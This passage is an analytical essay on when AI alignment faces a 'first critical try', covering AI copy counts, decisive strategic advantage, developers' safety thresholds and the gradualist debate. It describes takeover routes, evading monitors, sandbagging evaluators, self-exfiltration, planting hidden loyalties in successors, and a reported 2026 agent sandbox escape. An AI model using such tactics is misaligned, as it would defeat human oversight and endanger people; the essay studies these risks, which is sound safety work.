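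The estimate depends on how much more computing power it takes to train the AI than to run it. If an AI took the same computing power to run but a thousandth as much to train, the same calculation would give several hundred thousand copies, which is closer to the size of a large company than a large country. Their number might still grow, but people would have longer to respond.

More recent estimates suggest that large numbers of AIs are realistic. Jason Li of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Those chips belong to many owners, whereas Karnofsky's copies all start with one developer. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI could deploy tens of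 millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. They also noted that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than their own estimate.

A headcount also leaves out speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed, and the faster copies could also plan and react much more quickly than the people trying to stop them.

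Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to keep running if people tried to switch off their servers. They might use deception, threats or honest promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and machines for them. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to work normally. Once they had a safe base, they could build weapons and break into other systems until people hesitated to attack. Karnofsky calls these details speculative. He assumes that the AIs people rely on for help would join the revolt, and the details are much less convincing if many of those AIs stay loyal and report what they see.

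Like Yudkowsky, he doesn't expect a balance of power among AIs to protect people, because if the AIs coordinate, the outcome depends on the total strength of each side. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as full of "dry tinder". If human-level AI existed but people ran very little of it, a single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies, recruit some allies, earn money and rent more machines with little competition. Self-exfiltration would then be close to the critical threshold. An escaped copy would have much less room to grow if many loyal AIs already used and guarded the available computers.

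### What counts as one AI

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies could count as one AI or as several hundred million. In 2024 Carlsmith roughly counted AIs as a single agent if they had a common origin and worked towards the same outcomes in the world. This includes copies of a model and successors that it trains to share its goals, but not similar AIs from different companies or copies that each want power for themselves. He compares such copies to a selfish person's clones, who would not be on the same side just because they were identical.

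In 2025 Carlsmith suggested a simpler rule that counts each running copy of a set of weights as a separate AI. If Karnofsky's copies share a goal, the older rule makes them one AI with a unilateral DSA, which is what Carlsmith most wants to prevent. Under the newer rule, no single copy could take over, and the copies have at most a coordination DSA. A promise never to let any single AI gain a DSA would therefore prohibit this situation under the older rule but not the newer one.

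Each rule has a practical drawback. A developer can count running copies by looking at its servers, but the risk from all the copies together can be high even if the risk from each one is low. The older rule groups together the AIs that would fight on the same side, but applying it requires knowing what the AIs want, which alignment researchers are unsure of. Carlsmith says the choice of rule matters less than how easily the AIs could coordinate, how much they would want to, and how likely they are to be misaligned together. For instance, monitoring messages between copies makes coordination harder whether they count as one AI or many.

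### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could do terrible damage without being able to take over. Sotala calls this lower level of capability a major strategic advantage (MSA), meaning that it is sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI could reach this level without being superintelligent, through one or two dangerous skills such as biological warfare or manipulating people. Sotala points out that a person with ordinary human intelligence could already start a third world war if authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal.

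He also doubts that every misaligned AI would wait for a DSA. An AI that expected a rival to move first might attack despite a slim chance of success, because its chances would only get worse if it waited. In one of his scenarios, many developers build moderately capable AIs, several of these AIs rebel for this reason, and society contains them only after catastrophic damage.

Humanity could recover from such a disaster, so an MSA alone doesn't create a first critical try, but the damage could lower the critical threshold. Sotala describes a period of "global turbulence", in which damaged institutions find it harder to coordinate and plan, and another out-of-control AI does even more harm. Since a DSA depends on the world's defences, an AI that could not have taken over before the disaster might be able to afterwards.

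Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is too narrow in one respect. The Effective Altruism Forum entry notes that domination may require much more than destruction, perhaps including safety from all future attacks. An AI that could kill everyone but would stop working soon afterwards could not dominate the world, so it would have no DSA by Bostrom's definition, even though nobody would survive to correct the mistake. A DSA works as the critical threshold only if the power to kill everyone also counts as one.

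### No exact moment

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of degree, because an attempt has some probability of success. There may be no specific point at which a system "gets" a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Developers might instead build a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed at taking over than the last.

Suppose that four successive models would have a 1%, 10%, 40% and 90% chance of taking over if they tried. Only the last clearly fits the phrase "would succeed if it tried". But if there were a one in five chance that the 10% model would try, releasing it would carry a 2% risk of takeover. The company would be depending on that model not to try well before any model had a full decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

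In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses a broader idea that allows for this. Humanity is in a "global vulnerability condition" when its continued power depends on some mixture of AIs choosing not to seek power despite a substantial chance of success and people succeeding in restricting what AIs can do. He suggests that talk of a first critical try can mean that humanity will at some point enter this condition, and he thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads there.

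This broader definition moves the threshold earlier. A superintelligence in a secure data centre might be unable to take over now, but if it could do so as soon as the security failed, humanity is already vulnerable. The definition also makes the distinction between what AIs can do and what they choose to do less sharp. Carlsmith compares the situation to crime, which people prevent both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A developer might likewise rely partly on good security and partly on its models' good motives, and shift gradually from one to the other as the models improve. A drawback of the definition is that someone has to decide how large a chance of success is "substantial", and Carlsmith gives no figure.

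### Losing control without a takeover

Humans might also lose control even if no AI or group of AIs ever gains a DSA. A commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 essay thinks the most likely near-term failure starts this way, with more capable AI gradually eroding meaningful human control and DSAs arriving only later. For this commenter, a first critical try begins when people start a new process that has a significant chance of going badly, would make disaster much more likely if it did, and is one they are unlikely to stop, either because they can't or because they just don't. The commenter's example is AI assistants speeding up research tenfold when people can control each assistant but nobody has a plan for controlling the system as a whole.

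Sotala describes a related case in which a company officially uses an AI only for advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, and the AI effectively runs the company, though the managers could overrule it at any time. Whether an AI with this kind of influence over the whole world would have a DSA depends on whether we judge "would succeed if it tried" on the assumption that people will keep obeying it. If we do, the AI may have a DSA even if it couldn't win a fight. If people would instead resist once they noticed a takeover, it doesn't have one, but they might never notice anything to resist.

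Carlsmith's long-term correlation DSA partly covers this case because it requires no common plan, though he admits that it stretches the word "strategic". But it still involves AIs that seek power in harmful ways, whereas every assistant in the commenter's example might do exactly what its user asks. Showing that no AI or group of AIs has a DSA would rule out a successful takeover, but not a harmful process that people could have stopped but let continue.

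## Critical as a list of dangerous abilities

Nobody can safely test whether an AI would succeed in taking over, so many developers have replaced the single critical threshold with a list of specific abilities that they can test. For instance, they can check whether a model recognises an evaluation, hides a change it has made to a program, or gets a file out of a locked-down computer. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, welcomed early projects of this kind, which measured, among other things, how well language models could replicate on their own, understand their own situation, persuade people and do machine-learning research.

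Such a list is meant to work as a set of tripwires. OpenAI used that word in its first policy on catastrophic risk, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), where it looked for the smallest set that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to trip. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind similarly traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. It treats a model below all these levels as acceptable to develop and release, because the model should lack the abilities the harm requires.

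This is an inability argument, and it works only if the list includes necessary abilities, those without which no irrecoverable failure could happen. To show that a first critical try has begun, one must show that the system has sufficient abilities, meaning that a misaligned system with them would cause an irrecoverable failure if it tried. An ability can be worth testing for without being necessary or sufficient. Evading oversight, deceiving evaluators, self-exfiltration and causing irreversible harm come up repeatedly in this debate.

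### Evading oversight

An AI evades oversight when it hides actions that people would stop if they knew about them. Google DeepMind divides the ability into situational awareness, which lets a model discover and use the relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth, which lets it get around basic oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades the ability in tiers. A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection under a variety of evaluation methods. In the top tier, people who monitor the model and read its written reasoning can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading their control.

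The case for calling this ability critical is that people can only learn from failures they notice. If an engineer finds that an AI has tampered with a program, the engineer can repair it and the developer can investigate the model. If nobody notices the tampering, the damage can build up and nobody learns from it. People would then have lost the usual way of making machines reliable, even though nothing fatal had happened yet.

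Evasion alone isn't sufficient for an irrecoverable failure. A shopping assistant might secretly favour one brand for years without being caught, and the harm would be limited to customers overpaying for some products. Evasion isn't necessary either. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system, the operators authorise an AI to build molecular machinery. They could watch every step and still approve it, because they don't understand what the machinery will do. An AI strong enough to defeat every army could also act openly, since it would gain little by hiding.

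The capability level that counts as critical also depends on the quality of oversight. Google DeepMind's wording is that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Better monitoring could change that judgement even if the model stayed the same. The judgement also depends on how much the developer knows, since a developer who knows little about a model can rule out very little. OpenAI has likewise treated some models as having crossed a threshold, despite having no direct evidence of this, because it couldn't rule it out.

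### Deceiving evaluators

Evaluators test an AI system and judge what it can safely be trusted with. Deceiving them is one way to defeat oversight, and it may persuade them to lift a restriction that an AI hiding from a monitor would only get around. The AI could deceive them by hiding an ability, which is called sandbagging, or by hiding its aims, as a schemer would.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging as a subject the company is still researching. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the deception, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real abilities.

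A model capable of deception could hide the other abilities on the list, because developers use tests to decide whether a model has them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own safety standard for misaligned systems but does not guarantee it, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic also expects that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the work behind its risk assessments. People would then have to consider whether the systems being assessed had tampered with the evidence.

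The ability to deceive evaluators isn't sufficient to make a capability level critical, because a weak model that got released by sandbagging could do only limited damage, and its developer could withdraw it. It isn't necessary either, because evaluators can be wrong without being deceived. For example, the tests might not include a real chance of taking over. A developer in a hurry might also skip the tests, or release the model despite a bad result.

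Deception can make an inability argument look sound when it isn't, so that a developer begins a critical try without knowing it.

### Self-exfiltration

Leike gave the best-known case for treating self-exfiltration as a key threshold. He argued that, for the near future, a good rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model is whether it runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs elsewhere, even a developer who legally owns it has to contact whoever manages the machines, and they might not answer or might refuse to help, so stopping the model quickly could be very difficult or impossible. He also thought nobody could reverse an escape, since copying weights is easy and finding every backup is very hard. A model capable of self-exfiltration could therefore leave its developer's control, and the developer would be relying on its alignment to keep it from doing so.

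Gaining the ability to self-exfiltrate closely resembles a first critical try, because people begin to rely on alignment at a point where they can't undo a failure. Developers can test for this ability, for example by rehearsing the escape with worthless files in place of the real weights. OpenAI made it an official threshold in December 2023. A model reached the "Critical" level of autonomy if it could self-exfiltrate under the security then in place, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", or if it could do AI research with full autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that a model which had escaped or was replicating successfully would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. Because the definition referred to current security, the company could raise the threshold by improving its security.

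Leike's argument shows that the copying is irreversible, but not that the harm is. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until somebody, or some AI, runs them, and running a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware. People don't have to find every backup as long as they can keep the copies from running for long or from achieving much.

Self-exfiltration isn't sufficient on its own to make a capability level critical. Suppose an escaped copy of an AI rents machines from a cloud company under a false name. The company notices an unpaid bill and switches the machines off, and the developer warns other providers what to look for. The copy's backups may survive forever, but people have recovered from the failure and learned from it. It would be different if the copy could earn more than it cost to run, hide among ordinary customers and keep improving itself, but those are abilities beyond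 self-exfiltration.

People have already recovered from a less serious escape. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident*, OpenAI later paused some of its internal deployment work and rebuilt parts of its safety system. Reaching the internet is easier than self-exfiltration because the agent's weights can stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still turn it off. The incident was still a warning, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from it that nobody should rely on sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) alone to contain highly capable models.

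Self-exfiltration isn't necessary either, because a trusted system may have no reason to escape. Anthropic thinks the near-term danger of AI sabotage is most likely to come from systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could influence how the company trains and deploys its successors, and could tamper with the evidence about their safety. It already has excellent computers and its developer's trust, and would lose both by escaping. Leike's rule of thumb fails here because the developer wouldn't control the model even though it was on the developer's own servers.

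### Causing irreversible harm

Irreversible damage, meaning damage from which humanity would never recover, need not be immediate. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI research assistant might plant a hidden loyalty in the model that will replace it. Nobody would be hurt that day, but the developer might later trust the replacement with far more power.

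Anthropic adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. That makes sense for a hidden loyalty, because engineers who found it in time could retrain or delete the model. But some harm would be irreversible even if everybody saw it happening, such as an AI releasing machines that copied themselves faster than people could destroy them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

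Developers' frameworks also cover much smaller harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company closely tracks an ability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The definition of systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than a billion dollars. Humanity could recover from disasters of that size, so a company's use of "critical" for a level doesn't necessarily mean that failure there would be irrecoverable.

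An irrecoverable failure requires irreversible harm, but no single AI has to be able to cause that harm. Several AIs might cause it together, or people might keep depending on a harmful process until they could no longer stop it.

Whether the ability is sufficient depends on what "able" means. If it means able to succeed despite everything people would do to prevent the damage, the ability is sufficient by definition, and naming it adds nothing to the original argument. If it means able to do the damage when nobody interferes, developers can study the ability in a laboratory, but it is not sufficient. For example, an agent that knows how to plant a hidden loyalty poses little danger if careful reviewers check every change it proposes and it has no other way to affect the training.

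### The wording of developers' thresholds

The three companies' current policies contain no threshold for "able to take over". The levels closest to loss of control are these, with a "safety case" meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use:

| Company and date of policy | Level | What the company does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness: the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Assesses the remaining risk periodically, including from high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable |
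| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | AI research: models have substantially sped up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Requires a safety case before external or high-risk internal use, and recommends stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical self-improvement: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
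| Anthropic, July 2026 | High-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AIs that have wide access and some skill at acting alone and in secret, so that grave sabotage is plausible | Describes the AIs' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research: models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress | Carries out ambitious security projects, logs all critical development work, assesses alignment and seeks outside review |

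Google DeepMind's stealth level comes from its work on "instrumental reasoning" (working out which steps would serve a goal). Its earlier framework mainly concerned people misusing AI, and it introduced the instrumental reasoning approach in February 2025 to address deceptive alignment, which it described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). The stealth level requires only that a model could plausibly undermine control, so it is a good point to start looking for danger, but reaching it is weak evidence that a takeover would succeed.

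Anthropic's high-stakes level is the only one in the table that explicitly depends on access and use, so a company could cross it just by giving a model broad access to its training systems. The definition also requires that the model plausibly could carry out sabotage if something directed it to, deliberately or by accident, but not that it has a tendency to do so. This makes the level close to the idea of a critical try.

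All three companies' policies also set a threshold for automating AI research. This ability is dangerous indirectly, because it could quickly produce a successor that is good at escaping and deceiving people. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks would then appear faster than its oversight could deal with them. Automated research is a reason to expect the critical threshold soon, but it isn't the same threshold, because an AI could commit irreversible sabotage without speeding up research, and a company might automate its research while keeping the resulting systems contained.

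The pace of progress is hard to measure. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so "double the rate of progress" means achieving about 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity need not have that effect. OpenAI requires faster progress to continue for several months, so the company would already have been exposed to the danger for that long when the requirement was met. Its alternative test, a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier signal.

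In July 2026 Anthropic changed its definition again. The part of its threshold that concerns pace would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by the same amount, keeping the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant pace might simply continue. But even at a constant pace, AIs might be doing much of the company's research, and people would depend heavily on their honesty. This part of the threshold leaves out that dependence, which matters for loss of control. Anthropic's level for high-stakes settings covers it better.

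Anthropic seems to have reached its research threshold, which covers greatly accelerated AI development. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the research-administration organisation CASRAI, reports that Anthropic first wrote in its filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had changed this to "has met" by 10 November 2026. People can still correct their mistakes, so reaching a listed threshold doesn't by itself cause an irrecoverable failure, but it may mean that they now rely on alignment in more important places.

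### What the companies dropped or loosened

OpenAI departed most clearly from Leike's view. In April 2025 it dropped "model autonomy" as a category, including the rule that a model able to self-exfiltrate was at the Critical level. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category with its own thresholds. It made autonomous replication a "research category", along with long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities but sets no thresholds for them that would require it to halt development.

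OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that its accounts of how replication and long-range autonomy would lead to harm were not mature enough for it to track these abilities. It also defines the replication category to exclude any harm that depends on abilities it tracks elsewhere.

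A company could reasonably concentrate on what an AI does after it escapes, since an escape does harm mainly through those later steps. But this approach works badly for a system more capable than its makers, because they may be unable to describe in advance how it would do harm. Self-exfiltration is a useful tripwire because nobody has to predict what the AI would do after it escaped.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI's new framework for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication and evading safeguards, although OpenAI had moved replication to the less binding list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, praises the attention to misaligned models inside the company but calls the framework weak as a commitment, because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

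OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It may do so only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The abilities it had moved to the research list partly returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose highest tier for loss of control includes acquiring resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

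Anthropic had moved away from a replication threshold earlier. Its first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint that would prompt only further evaluation and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that replication at the level it first considered didn't require the stricter safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research.

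The larger change came in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the earlier policy as setting required safeguards for each capability level and including a commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer in the industry with AIs in high-stakes settings make a strong argument that those AIs won't commit irreversible sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but no longer promises to stop if it can't.

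Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it can't yet argue strongly that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead. The second is when its protections are worse than those of its relevant competitors and it has strong evidence that they can all make that argument. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

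The earlier thresholds had also become difficult to apply. The previous policy required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that less would depend on the judgement about the threshold.

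Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify as looser or stricter. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* still treated the critical levels for misalignment as exploratory illustrations, and the company set no explicit rules for deciding when the risk was acceptable. In April 2026, it put stealth and situational awareness in a new class of "tracked" levels, for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. "Tracked" sounds less urgent than "critical", but the level for stealth and situational awareness now has rules for accepting risk.

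Those rules leave plenty of room for judgement. The company can rely on alignment, accepting the risk from a model at the stealth level if it concludes that the model very probably lacks the propensities needed to cause significant harm. The safeguards rule covers external release and high-risk internal use, while further development requires only adequate security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the update as an improvement overall but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

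OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 for reasons other than a model crossing a threshold for deception or escape. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence about an upcoming model's hacking ability, and says the company needs an approach broader than its current framework. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Both companies were evidently willing to act on concerns that their lists of loss-of-control thresholds didn't capture.

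### Combinations of abilities

The four abilities are more informative together than separately. The table below assumes that a misaligned AI has a chance to use its abilities and tries to. "Irreversible harm" has its laboratory meaning here, which is that the AI could do the damage if nobody interfered.

| What the AI can do | Would the failure be irrecoverable? |
|---|---|
| Evade oversight, deceive evaluators and self-exfiltrate, but cause only reversible harm | No, although people might take a long time to find and repair the damage |
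| Cause irreversible harm, but none of the other three | Only if people approve the harmful act without understanding it, or can't stop it in time |
| Cause irreversible harm and deceive evaluators | Yes, if the deception wins it enough access to act before anyone can respond |
| Cause irreversible harm and self-exfiltrate | Yes, if the escaped copy can keep running long enough to do the damage |
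| Cause irreversible harm and evade oversight | Yes, if it stays hidden until the damage is done, and it need not escape |

A developer who tested only for deception, evasion and escape would miss the system in the second row, which might be entirely open about what it was doing. Whether a system meets the conditions in the last three rows also depends on its surroundings. Tighter access could defeat the deceptive system, closer monitoring of rented computers the escaped one, and better monitoring could expose the hidden one, without making any of them less capable.

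## The view that there is no single critical point

If better monitoring can make a deadly combination of abilities survivable, the danger from AI may grow gradually, with no single level at which it begins. Gradualists expect AI to improve in many small steps, so people learn from many failures before one could be fatal. More pessimistic writers think humanity could lose control through changes that build up across the economy, politics and culture, even if no AI ever becomes able to take over.

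### Whether weaker systems can teach enough

Christiano made the gradualist objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He complained that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The first can be true without the second, just as a student who can sit an exam only once may still take practice papers. Christiano expected people to learn a lot by trial and error, as in ordinary research. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem.

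Yudkowsky does think people learn from failure. In *AGI Ruin* he says that none of the difficulties he lists would be beyond human science given a century and unlimited retries. For example, researchers spent decades building neural networks with sigmoids, complicated functions that pass on training signals poorly. They later found that the ReLU, a much simpler function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, worked far better. Yudkowsky thinks equally simple and robust alignment methods may exist, but that people will face the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

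The question is then whether people will learn enough in time. In the discussion under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one commenter compared Christiano's objection to telling somebody worried about the rent that selling paintings brings in money, when they already know that and want to know whether they will sell enough this month. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the disagreement is then about quantities, and that neither *AGI Ruin* nor the 2026 essay has an argument that could settle how much carries over from weaker systems.

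In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks people can lower that probability by doing alignment research on weaker AIs, getting useful work out of them and using them to strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the next ones. The process repeats until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest safely. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but on his account the risk need not jump from nothing to near certainty at any of them.

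Kokotajlo suggested that "first" and "critical" are matters of degree. A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything before it. For example, sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is hardly a first try, while launching the first rocket to leave the atmosphere clearly was. Developers can make a try less of a first by testing in realistic conditions, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring that would contain a failure.

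The problem is still dangerous without a single critical point. Kokotajlo thinks people might have about a two-thirds chance of passing one such try if the only other problem were their usual optimism about their own projects. But he expects several tries, because each generation of AI would help build the next. At those odds, the chance of passing two independent tries would be four in nine. He then accounts for competitive pressure, the secrecy of AI companies and their poor understanding of their own systems, and arrives at an 80–90% chance of failure if the companies carry on with their present plans. This last step is a judgement, and someone who expects preparation to help more could get a much lower number from the same framework.

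### Barak's sequence of models

Barak gives the most detailed account of how lessons from weaker models might carry over to stronger ones. He imagines a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each deployed before the next arrives. In this scenario, developers only have to use what they learned from the first *n* models to make model *n* + 1 safe, so they never have to go in one step from a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe to an AI that can conquer the world.

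Barak rewrites Yudkowsky and Soares's story of the co-worker tried out as mock dictator of a town. In his version, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a junior worker and then manages other Bobs. He later becomes the real mayor of a town, then governor of a province, and finally ruler of the country. For his betrayal to come as a complete surprise, every Bob would have had to hide his intentions perfectly at each stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. Many copies of many companies' models would also be running at once, so even if each judged its chances sensibly, people would probably catch some of them.

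If models do tend to pursue their own aims in secret, Barak therefore expects failures to grow in size, perhaps exponentially, well before any of them could kill everyone. He doesn't conclude that humanity will be safe, because people might explain the failures away or fix each symptom without fixing the cause. But the disaster would then come after many missed chances to prevent it.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits this picture quite well, since people noticed a serious failure and OpenAI responded to it. But one incident can't show what proportion of failures people notice, and Barak's argument depends on that proportion staying high as models improve.

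Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even if progress is gradual, people must still generalise from survivable failures to fatal ones. This is correct, and Barak more or less accepts it, but he thinks people will be able to do it. He doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, which is roughly what happens in the book's story. He says that if superintelligence instead required a wholly different kind of AI, people should expect it to take longer and worry less about current systems. A commenter objected that a new idea could arrive at any time and add to the progress developers are already making by scaling up.

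Some of Barak's other critics question whether failures would become more severe gradually. One argued that current safety methods make failures rarer without limiting how bad they can be. For example, an agent might delete a customer's files once in every thousand jobs, while its successor is ten times more reliable but runs a power grid. The successor might work for years without trouble and then black out a country, with no medium-sized failure in between.

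Another commenter, writing under the 2026 essay, compared gradual AI progress to testing whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. If the danger begins at some large yield, setting off a bomb a tenth as big and then one a fifth as big doesn't make the full-sized test any safer. The small tests would help if physicists could use them to measure what determines whether the air ignites. Similarly, a long run of safe models is reassuring only if developers can learn something from it about why the models behave safely.

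Greenblatt's objection to Barak is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a jump in capability. Suppose that every scheming AI above some level X can hide reliably, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The schemers that are easy to catch may differ in important ways from the ones that aren't. When a method seems to work on a model near X, researchers also can't tell whether it removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it.

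Greenblatt calls this case relatively pessimistic but not implausible, and he broadly agrees that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance. His case assumes that the schemers will wait, perhaps for a successor to take over on their behalf. Barak doubts that a model would wait, especially if it already had enough power to pursue its goals. Greenblatt suggests that researchers could try to create schemers with goals that other AIs don't share, because those schemers would have more reason to take risks or accept a deal.

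One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming argued that the rate of observed misbehaviour should fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them directly against whatever misbehaviour they have seen. Developers would take this for progress whether or not the models had improved. Barak replied to Greenblatt that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but that research would still be useful if it showed these problems getting worse. This depends on the research being able to detect such a change, which his co-author doubts.

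### Trial and error with an upper limit

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns the gradualist view into a procedure for "early AGI", systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers train a model, then look for misalignment in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. Once the model seems well aligned, they release it but keep monitoring it, and go back a step if they find another warning sign.

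The essay's hypothesis is that this loop will probably end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. No single check is reliable, but half a dozen good ones should be enough at this level of capability. To get past them all, a model would have to act on a harmful plan that never appeared in its written reasoning or in the readable parts of its internal state.

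Repeating the loop makes it less reliable, because each round selects for models that happen to pass the checks. Anthropic's essay estimates that with excellent versions of all its proposed checks, developers might plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could select a dangerous model that the checks miss.

The approach also has an upper limit, because its two main assumptions, that developers can align a model by known methods and can tell if they fail, are likely to start breaking down for systems substantially better than humans at reasoning. Anthropic hopes that by then trustworthy AI researchers will be helping to find better methods. So even this defence of trial and error implies that lessons from weaker systems will at some point stop applying to stronger ones. The limit may not be sharp, and it may come well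 before or after AIs are able to take over, but developers will need to know roughly where it is.

### Capability and power

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. She disagrees, arguing that the claim that current alignment work is bound to fail requires future AIs to be so unlike current ones that studying current ones is no use.

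Much of the argument that followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover. Sable thinks overnight, using newly invented methods, and comes up with a plan to escape. A defender of the book said that this was only a stronger version of things real models already do, and that safeguards have often failed in unexpected ways. For instance, companies trained early chatbots to refuse English requests for drug recipes, and users later got around this by asking in Portuguese. Clara Collier replied that if Sable is just a stronger version of existing models, it is unclear why lessons from those models wouldn't help contain it.

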